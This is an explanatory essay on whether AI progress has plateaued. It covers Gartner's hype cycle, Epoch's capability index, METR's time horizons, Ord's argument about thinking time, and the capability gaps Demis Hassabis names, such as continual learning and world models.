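Gartner's Japanese chart puts "frontier AI" at the peak, while the firm still places generative AI in the trough. The leading frontier models are generative AI, since they produce text and program code. A technology's position on the curve can therefore depend heavily on the name used, and a model such as GPT-6 Astra could be placed at either point.

Separate names are reasonable because a chatbot that drafts emails and a frontier model that works for hours on a programming problem are different products for different buyers. People can be disappointed by the chatbot while expecting a lot from the frontier model. Linden and Fenn explicitly allowed for such differences in 2003, when they placed speech recognition further along in call centres, where it was recovering, than on desktop computers, where it was still in the trough. The Japanese chart also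 covers a different market from the worldwide one.

Predictions based on Gartner's curve are hard to disprove because a technology's successor can enter the curve under a new name. If frontier AI disappoints people in 2027, for example, its successor can start at the beginning. Someone who expects a slump could then cite the old name's place in the trough, while someone who expects AGI soon could cite the new name. Gartner publishes more than 130 charts a year covering over 1,900 innovations, so both sides have many placements on the curve to choose from.

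A name can also stay the same while the technology changes. Cloud AI services, which let companies use AI over the internet, were on the slope of enlightenment in 2023. In 2024 Gartner moved them back to the bottom of the trough, explaining that many new generative AI services had entered the market and that customers had trouble with their capacity, reliability and cost. On the standard curve, a technology that has reached the slope shouldn't go back. The move seems more likely to reflect the new products in the category than a decline in companies' ability to use the old ones.

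AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, fit the curve poorly too. The Japanese chart puts them at the peak, where Linden and Fenn expected almost no adoption. But according to Gartner, 17 percent of organisations worldwide have deployed them. Some of these deployments may be small, but agents are clearly past the prototype stage.

### The case for the curve as a guide to timing

The curve's defenders can reasonably reply that Gartner designed it to help companies decide when to adopt a technology. Gartner describes the charts as a way to judge how a technology might solve a business problem and to manage its introduction. Linden and Fenn mainly advised companies not to buy a technology just because everyone is excited about it, or reject it just because the excitement has gone. They suggested that even adventurous companies should adopt a technology before the trough only if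 it matters to their strategy. They recommended other tools for ranking technologies against each other.

This is sensible advice, and it doesn't require every technology to follow the curve. In one well-known success, a colleague of Fenn's used the curve in 1999 to predict a bust in internet businesses, which came in 2001. But a single correct prediction can't show how often such warnings are right. Internet use also kept growing after the bust, so even then the curve was a better guide to investors' expectations than to the technology's future.

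The reply is harder to reconcile with how Gartner has presented the curve. Linden and Fenn wrote that it leads people to expect that "most technologies will inevitably progress" through enthusiasm and disillusionment. If only a fifth go through the whole sequence, "inevitably" is wrong, and this matters even for decisions about timing. Suppose a company buys a technology in the trough and loses its whole investment if the technology doesn't recover. If the chance of recovery is 40 percent, the profit from a recovery must be more than 1.5 times the investment for the company to come out ahead on average (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6). If recovery were certain, any profit would be enough. The company can reduce the risk by waiting to see how other customers fare, but then it is using their results to decide and doesn't need the curve.

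Gartner's advice may also affect what happens to a technology. Gartner has more than 10,000 client companies, according to Shi and Herniman, and Steinert and Leifer describe the hype cycle as a strong influence on large companies' investment decisions. If enough clients postpone buying AI because Gartner has placed it in the trough, suppliers will sell less and the placement will look correct. *Mirage of maturity* (Akiyama, Long and Yoshida, 2026) argues that social dynamics alone can generate the whole pattern, including the recovery, even if the technology's maturity never changes. If so, even ten years in which AI's reputation followed Gartner's curve perfectly would not show whether AI systems had improved.

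## What capability measurements show after each declared plateau

People have repeatedly announced that AI is about to stop improving. The best-known claims date from March 2022, November 2024 and August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Benchmarks can show whether these claims were right, at least for the kinds of task they contain, while Gartner's curve can't because it measures expectations. Benchmark scores kept rising for at least a year after each announcement. It is harder to tell how much progress toward AGI those scores represent.

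### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks tend to become too easy to separate the leading models within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining about 40 benchmarks into one scale, much as an examination board compares students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark as

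1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the scores of many models. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

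For example, ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark that preceded ARC-AGI-3, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 25 percent on it, and a model at 150 should score 72 percent. But a model at 165 should score 98.4 percent and one at 167 should score 98.9 percent, so the puzzles barely distinguish the strongest models, and Epoch AI needs harder benchmarks to compare them.

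The ECI has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. No ECI score marks AGI either, so nobody can predict when AGI will arrive by extending the trend line.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its scale. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. If h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task that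 takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The length h is the 50 percent time horizon. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

| Model | Released or tested | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
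| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's table of January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, lowering recent values by up to 20 percent. GPT-5's horizon had been only 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's previous set of tasks, so individual values can change considerably when METR revises its tasks or analysis.

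The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the time a horizon takes to double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest human testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

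Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's chart probably exaggerates progress in 2023 and 2024, when the best models crossed the 3-to-30-minute range. This can't explain the growth from one hour to more than 16.

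### March 2022: "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In his *Nautilus* essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities that might stop holding, and that AI might already be approaching diminishing returns. His evidence included DeepMind research which found that models larger than GPT-3 had improved less on reasoning, common sense and truthfulness than on other tests.

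GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year later, scored 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. DeepMind's Gopher had scored 60 percent in late 2021. Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and found growth of about 8 points a year up to April 2024, but warned that the values from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

Exam scores are evidence against only part of Marcus's argument, because he had also written that the measures then improving didn't capture genuine comprehension. GPT-4 still made up facts. Marcus recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, and he later cited models that run code while they reason as support. But the gains from making networks larger were not close to ending in 2022.

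### November 2024: the limits of pretraining

The next claim of a plateau came from inside the industry. The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had been one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from pretraining had levelled off. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall". At a conference in December, Sutskever explained that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text doesn't, because there is only one internet.

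OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. In the ECI table that Epoch AI published in September 2026, it scores 137.6, 11 points above GPT-4 after nearly two years of work. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already reached 142.7 ten weeks earlier. The best score available when the reports appeared was 136.6, for o1-mini. A year later, Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1.

Sutskever was therefore largely right about the method he was discussing. Conventional models gained about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, even though training compute grew about fivefold a year. People who took his remark to mean that AI as a whole had stalled were wrong, because laboratories had already found something else to scale up, and reasoning models were on sale two months before the reports about Orion.

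### August 2025: GPT-5

Altman had encouraged high expectations of GPT-5, but the launch went badly. A fault in the software that chose between a fast model and a slower one made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day, and many users demanded the older GPT-4o back. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin (2026) describes how a story spread among journalists and academics that GPT-5 proved progress had more or less stopped.

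GPT-5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was almost exactly in line with the trend from earlier OpenAI models. o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o3-pro scored 147.5 in June 2025, a rate of 14.6 points a year. A straight line through those two scores reaches 149.8 by GPT-5's release date, and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150 by definition, but that only sets the scale's units and doesn't affect whether GPT-5 falls on the line.

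People were disappointed by GPT-5 partly because they compared it with the wrong predecessor. It scored 24 points above GPT-4 but only 2.5 above o3-pro, which was two months old. OpenAI had already released most of the improvement in models with other names. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on the older tasks, which it described as an on-trend improvement.

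There were also better reasons for pessimism than a bad launch. Many researchers had hoped training models on mathematics and programming would make them good at messier work too, such as organising an event. Wiblin reports that this mostly didn't happen in 2025 and people found AI agents too unreliable to use.

The mood reversed within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, dismissed AI agents as "slop". Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by December Karpathy was calling them a powerful alien tool. Wiblin credits the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November. Yet Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 on the ECI, practically the same as GPT-5, which had caused the earlier pessimism.

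On METR's tasks, however, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 50 percent longer than GPT-5's. A small improvement in reliability can matter a lot to someone who delegates long tasks. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 1 percent of steps completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). Halving the error rate raises that to 61 percent. The ECI may miss such improvements, so a flat score over a few months would be weak evidence of a plateau.

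In the year after GPT-5's release, the highest ECI score rose by 12.5 points, to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. Four weeks after the anniversary, GPT-6 Astra reached 167. A small change in the end date can therefore substantially change an estimate of progress over a single year.

### One breakthrough or steady progress?

The ECI has risen at very different rates since GPT-4:

| Period | First and last model | Gain | Points per year |
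|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8 | 3 |
| June to December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 | 12.7 | 26 |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | o1 to GPT-5 | 7.3 | 11 |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 17 | 16 |

The last two periods average 14 points a year. The burst in the second half of 2024 coincides with the first reasoning models, which suggests that a single breakthrough changed the slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this idea by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checking how well each curve predicted results for models up to six months ahead. On three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictor was two straight lines, one for conventional models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line started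 higher and was two to three times as steep.

In Epoch AI's later fit, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 on the day OpenAI released its first ones, and the line for conventional models stood at 132.6. This initial jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. The steeper slope mattered more in the long run, because it has added roughly 8 extra points every year since.

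Some details fit the single-breakthrough explanation less well. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well as the two lines. Laboratories also began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer in the same few months, and the data can't separate their effects. Progress in conventional models also sped up, from 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 11 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the change of pace in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, although uncertainty in the scores makes such dates imprecise.

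The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model unusual machine-learning problems, only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Laboratories haven't trained their models for those conditions, which may explain the result, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration in the other measures could be an artefact. Researchers write new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so the tests aren't independent of the models.

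Most plausibly, reasoning models were a breakthrough and steady improvement has followed. The trend line has been straight since late 2024, with no clear second break. Epoch AI's fit to models released up to June 2026 predicted a score of 165.3 for a leading model in early September, with a 90 percent range of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, well within that range.

This partly supports the first forecast, because at least one gap that seemed to need a new idea closed without one. Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning or world models before AI agents became useful in late 2025, and the best explanation he knew was more scaling and reinforcement learning. But the straight line required exponentially growing resources, so we can't infer from it how fast AI would improve if investors stopped paying for that growth.

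### Newer measurements

On 5 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still put frontier AI progress at 14 points a year. The same day, METR published an investigation of Anthropic that suggested faster progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, on the company's own version of the ECI, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

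The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any company, and Anthropic was partly catching up. Claude Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind the leading model in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 took the lead the following June. Over that period, Anthropic's best public score rose at a rate of 23 points a year, compared with about 17 for the frontier as a whole.

METR also had data on models that Anthropic hadn't released. In July, Wiblin had argued that the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview probably came from training an unusually large model, and that progress had since returned to the old pace. He expected similar jumps every year or two, whenever a company trains a model larger than any before it, but not a permanently faster trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models' results could be read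 that way but argues that the unreleased models' results rule it out.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, but cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Outsiders can't check whether frontier progress has departed from the straight-line trend until those models, or equally good ones, become public.

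### The fastest rises

Single benchmarks can rise much faster than the ECI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it reported a best score of 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Astra also scored 99.9 percent using memory features that OpenAI had designed, but ARC Prize uses the 62.7 percent score to compare models.

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, but on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI had found errors in 42 percent of the problems across FrontierMath's four tiers. If the same share of Tier 4 had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored 58 percent on the original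 version. The corrections could then account for about 40 of the 93 points between the two scores, leaving a rise of more than 50 points.

Scores on a new benchmark often follow an S-shaped curve, as the ECI formula implies. Improvements barely raise a model's score while it is far below the benchmark's difficulty level, but near that level a modest improvement raises the score most of the way to the top. At a slope of 0.21, going from 5 to 95 percent requires a gain of 28 ECI points, which takes two years at the recent rate. Scores on both benchmarks rose faster than that, so either the benchmarks have steeper slopes or models improved faster at these kinds of task than in general.

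### Ord's argument about thinking time

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known argument that the rise since 2024 can't last. Reasoning models answer better partly because they have learned to reason and partly because they produce far more text before answering. Suppose an old model scores 40 percent, and a reasoning model scores 50 percent when it must answer at once and 80 percent when it has plenty of time. The extra time then accounts for 30 of the 40 points gained. According to Wiblin's summary of Ord's work, more than two-thirds of the actual improvement came from thinking time.

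If so, much of the gain was a one-off. Going from no thinking to a minute per question was affordable, but going from one minute to 100 would need far more chips than exist. Users also pay for thinking time with every answer, whereas a company pays for training once.

Ord also doubted that laboratories could keep scaling up reinforcement learning. A model gets a correction after every token during pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write hundreds of pages and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. That feedback carries at most one bit of information, and only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1 percent of the time. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might yield as little as a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. He calculated from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that matching the benefit of 100 times more thinking would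 take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Epoch AI objected that his data were too thin because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of those charts. Falling prices also weaken the argument. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that much benchmark progress came from more expensive models, but that the price of any fixed level of performance fell remarkably fast, so a minute of thinking that is too expensive this year may be affordable in two years.

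Later evidence has mostly gone against Ord's more worrying conclusion, that AI would become too expensive to use. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed METR's tasks and found that a successful AI run still cost about 3 percent as much as a human as the tasks grew longer. Models think for longer largely because people give them bigger jobs, which also cost more when a person does them. Wiblin had accepted Ord's argument in January but withdrew much of his support in July because of this result, while noting that it comes from one analysis of one benchmark.

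GPT-6 Astra has also improved without extra thinking. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that when the model couldn't write out intermediate steps, its 50 percent time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Before Astra, the same research project had predicted that such horizons might pass seven minutes by 2028. The estimate for Astra is rough because the tasks were almost too easy for it.

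Ord expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027, so he could still be right despite a fast 2026. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, but it likewise predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and companies can no longer multiply that share cheaply. The ECI showed no such slowdown by November 2026.

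### From benchmark scores to AGI

Even if the line stays straight, it may be based on the wrong tasks. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration consist mainly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so laboratories can use them for reinforcement learning on a huge scale. Progress may be much slower in fields where nobody can quickly judge whether an answer is good.

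METR's latest tests support this concern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations of public models, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on checkable tasks remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but designing good evaluations is part of an AI researcher's job.

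Two tests of office work show a similar contrast between well-defined tasks and messier ones. OpenAI's GDPval sets well-defined tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40 percent of the time. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 percent of the time, although the graders were by then AI systems instead of people. AA-Briefcase asks for about a month of work using thousands of disorganised files. Claude Fable 5 met every requirement of a task only about 3 percent of the time.

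Horizons have also become too long to measure reliably. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because the tasks behind its main chart include too few that the best models fail. People now estimate longer horizons from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that every five-point gain doubles the horizon at 80 percent reliability. At the current rate, that means a doubling about every four months. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours uses this method to estimate that the best public models have horizons of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that a relationship found on shorter tasks also holds for longer ones, which nobody has checked.

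A 50 percent horizon is also a low standard for replacing a worker. In METR's tests of tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always completed about a third of them, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where repeated attempts help. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours at 80 percent reliability. If its 50 percent horizon was exactly 16 hours, β in METR's formula is 1, and its 99 percent horizon is 16 hours divided by 99, or about ten minutes. Raising the 99 percent horizon to 16 hours would take 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at one every four months. The ten-minute figure is only an extrapolation of the curve, because METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, which would take many more short tasks to measure.

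Time horizons measured on real work are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated 80 percent horizons from figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI. He got about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR based task lengths on the times of people who had never seen the code before. An expert who works with it every day might finish up to ten times faster, so the same task would count as shorter.

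A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by only 20 months if real work improved as fast as benchmarks. Naam argues that real work is improving more slowly, because OpenAI's figure grew far less from June to October than the charts predicted. Four months is a short period, though, and employees may give the models harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. Wiblin knows of no evaluation that can show whether AI is closing the gap between messy tasks and clean ones, which he considers one of the most important open questions about AGI.

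## What current systems still lack

Listing what AI systems still can't do is one way to judge how far away AGI is, since benchmark scores don't show this. Demis Hassabis says they still lack continual learning, better memory, long-term planning, world models and consistency. He also thinks one or two breakthroughs might be enough. Both can be true only if a single breakthrough closes several gaps, or if existing methods can close some of them.

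### Hassabis's list and his count

In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but that, if pushed, he would expect to need one or two big innovations. He was sure only that large models like today's would be a key component of AGI. In April, The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reported that he still saw a need for several major advances and that the gains from scaling had shrunk slightly.

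He named much the same gaps in Y Combinator's *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), an interview from the end of that month. According to a Korean translation, *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*, he thought it about equally likely that AGI needs one or two more big ideas or that researchers could close the gaps by extending what they have. The newsletter The AI Corner reported this under a heading that called the design of AGI "90% solved", but in the remark it quotes, Hassabis said only that "there still might be one or 2 things missing".

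Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that by October he expected AGI sooner than before. Tom's Guide attributes his confidence partly to progress in AI agents, but still lists continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved.

### Why a released model stops learning

Training moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error. For a parameter w, the rule is

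new w = old w − step size × slope of the error

A company could keep applying this rule after release, using every conversation as a new example. But the rule reduces the error only on the current examples and doesn't protect what the model learned earlier.

Training a model on new material can make it lose what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, both equal to 1. It answers an old question with w₁ + w₂, and the right answer is 2. It answers a new question with w₁, and the right answer is 3. Training on the new question alone raises w₁ to 3, so the answer to the old question becomes 4. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 would get both right, but training reaches those values only if the examples still include the old question.

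The obvious remedy is to mix old examples with new ones. DeepMind's early Atari-playing program stored past moves and replayed them at random, and Hassabis points out that the brain also replays important experiences during sleep. For a frontier model, the old examples amount to trillions of tokens, so a company would need a sample small enough to afford to train on and broad enough to protect everything the model can do.

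Networks can also lose some of their ability to learn new tasks. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, and accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the least useful units. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. He may be right, but the experiment mainly tested learning new tasks rather than remembering old ones, and its networks were tiny compared with a language model.

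Companies also have practical reasons to leave the parameters alone. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a company can't afford a separately trained copy for each of its millions of users. An adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the original ones, would be cheaper. Instead of retraining every number in a 10,000 by 10,000 table, developers train two thin tables, 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 10,000, and add their product to the original. That takes 160,000 new numbers instead of 100 million. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests an adapter as one possible form of long-term memory.

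Models that keep learning after release pose a safety problem, because a company that tests a model beforehand can't know how it will behave after learning from the public. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016 and became so abusive that Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

### What long contexts and notes can replace

A language model can learn within a session, but the model itself is unchanged when the session ends. If someone explains the rules of a new card game, the model can play it because the explanation stays in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at once.

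One way around this is to make the window longer. An employee who hears or reads 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would take in 18 million words, or about 24 million tokens, over 250 working days. A window of one million tokens would hold about ten days of that work. Longer windows also require much more computation. A standard transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. Hassabis would rather make the window more efficient, so that the model keeps only what is important, as he thinks the brain does.

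Another way is to keep notes outside the model and put the relevant ones back into the model's context window when needed. This works well for facts, such as a client's dislike of phone calls, but it is much harder to write down what a good salesperson has learned from 500 conversations. The builders of expert systems ran into the same difficulty when specialists couldn't explain their own decisions. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google's first product of this kind, Personal Intelligence, was only "baby steps", and that he wanted something that "actually changes the model over time".

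Researchers have built small models that do change as they read. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model update some of its parameters as it read a document. It used long texts about as well as a standard transformer to predict the next token, and it ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding a particular detail, and its updates lasted only for that document. A model that learns on the job would have to keep useful updates for months without losing older skills.

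Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and document searches "capability contortions", because developers use one ability to make up for the lack of another. They think this fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. But customers don't care whether an assistant remembers something in its parameters or in a file. For many jobs a file may be good enough, in which case automating them doesn't require continual learning.

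### World models and planning

A world model predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and an action:

next situation = f(current situation, action)

A system can use such a model to plan. It tries many sequences of actions in the simulation, picks the one with the best predicted result, carries out the first action, checks what happened and plans again. Hassabis wants robots to work like this. He also thinks world models are essential for long-term plans, such as spending four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years.

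He regards Veo, Google's video generator, as an early step, because it can't produce a realistic scene without some grasp of how liquids and objects behave. But a video can look right and still be wrong, and small errors accumulate in a long simulation. If each predicted step is right 95 percent of the time, all 50 steps of a prediction will be right only about 8 percent of the time (0.95^50). People avoid this problem partly by planning in large steps. Someone choosing a degree thinks about graduation, not each morning's bus ride. A useful world model would need to do the same, which is why LeCun favours models that predict an abstract summary of a scene and ignore most of the visual detail.

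Hassabis and LeCun agree that current systems lack world models. Hassabis expects to combine world models with language models in a single system, while LeCun expects a different kind of system to replace language models.

### Inconsistent performance

Inconsistency is the hardest of these gaps to trace to one cause. In Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis observes that a model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make elementary mistakes when a question is phrased a certain way. Human experts who can solve a hard problem seldom fail at an easier version of it.

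An ordinary accuracy score can hide how inconsistently a model answers reworded questions. If a model gets 95 percent of questions right and its errors are independent, it will answer all of ten differently worded versions of a question correctly only about 60 percent of the time. Better training data or having the model check its answers might fix some of these errors, but neither would obviously count as a breakthrough.

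Hassabis also wants AI to find the right question. Observer reported that he told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that this ability separates great scientists from good ones. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations. The equations implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, which led to radio. A system trained only to predict electrical measurements might have predicted them perfectly without ever finding radio. The example shows that good prediction isn't enough to produce a new theory, but it doesn't rule out a language model finding one, since nobody trains language models only on measurements.

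### Ten scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the gaps directly. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They chose the abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and which psychologists derived from a century of human intelligence tests. They gave ten of these abilities 10 points each, so 100 points means AGI. They left out physical skills, which Hassabis includes.

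| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

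Both models scored zero on the tests of long-term memory storage, which are easy for people. One test is to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day, and another is to recall the ending of a story from the day before. GPT-5 also scored zero on avoiding made-up facts, on visual reasoning, and on a card-sorting task that requires working out an unstated rule from feedback.

But GPT-5 got full marks for planning, one of the abilities Hassabis considers missing. In the sample question, the model has to plan a 14-day trip to three cities with limited flights. The question contains all the information needed, and nothing unexpected happens along the way. GPT-5 could be good at such puzzles and still be bad at running a project for a year, so saying that a model has or lacks an ability means little without specifying the test.

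The scores have other limitations. People grade the tasks by hand, and different graders could reach different totals. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so its gains over GPT-4 are a better guide to how unevenly AI improves than to what current models can do. The total rose by 30 points between the two models, while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. A later model could gain some of the memory points by keeping notes, because it can recall an address without changing its parameters.

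### How much a single gap matters

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a kind of amnesia would severely limit an AI system that scored 90 points but had no long-term memory. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects for this reason to weighting all abilities equally. With equal weights, a system that scores 90 percent on speed gets 9 points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything.

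*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses measures in which strengths can't make up for weaknesses. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. GPT-5's four working-memory scores are 100, 0, 25 and 50 percent. Their ordinary average is 43.8 percent, but their geometric mean is 1.9 percent. It would be zero if the calculation didn't replace the zero score with a tiny positive number.

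The geometric mean of GPT-5's ten ability scores is zero because its long-term memory score is zero. If that score rose to 1 point out of 10, the ordinary total would go from 57 to 58 percent, while the geometric mean would jump from 0 to 49 percent, which is implausibly large for such a small improvement. Memory looks like a tenth of the problem under the ordinary average and nearly all of it under the geometric mean. Neither average can show how much closer to AGI solving continual learning would bring us, because that depends on how the abilities work together.

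### AI agents in charge of a shop

Running a business tests whether a manager can remember agreements, plan orders and avoid expensive mistakes, all for months. In 2025 the start-up Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI agent manages a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. It can store notes outside its context window.

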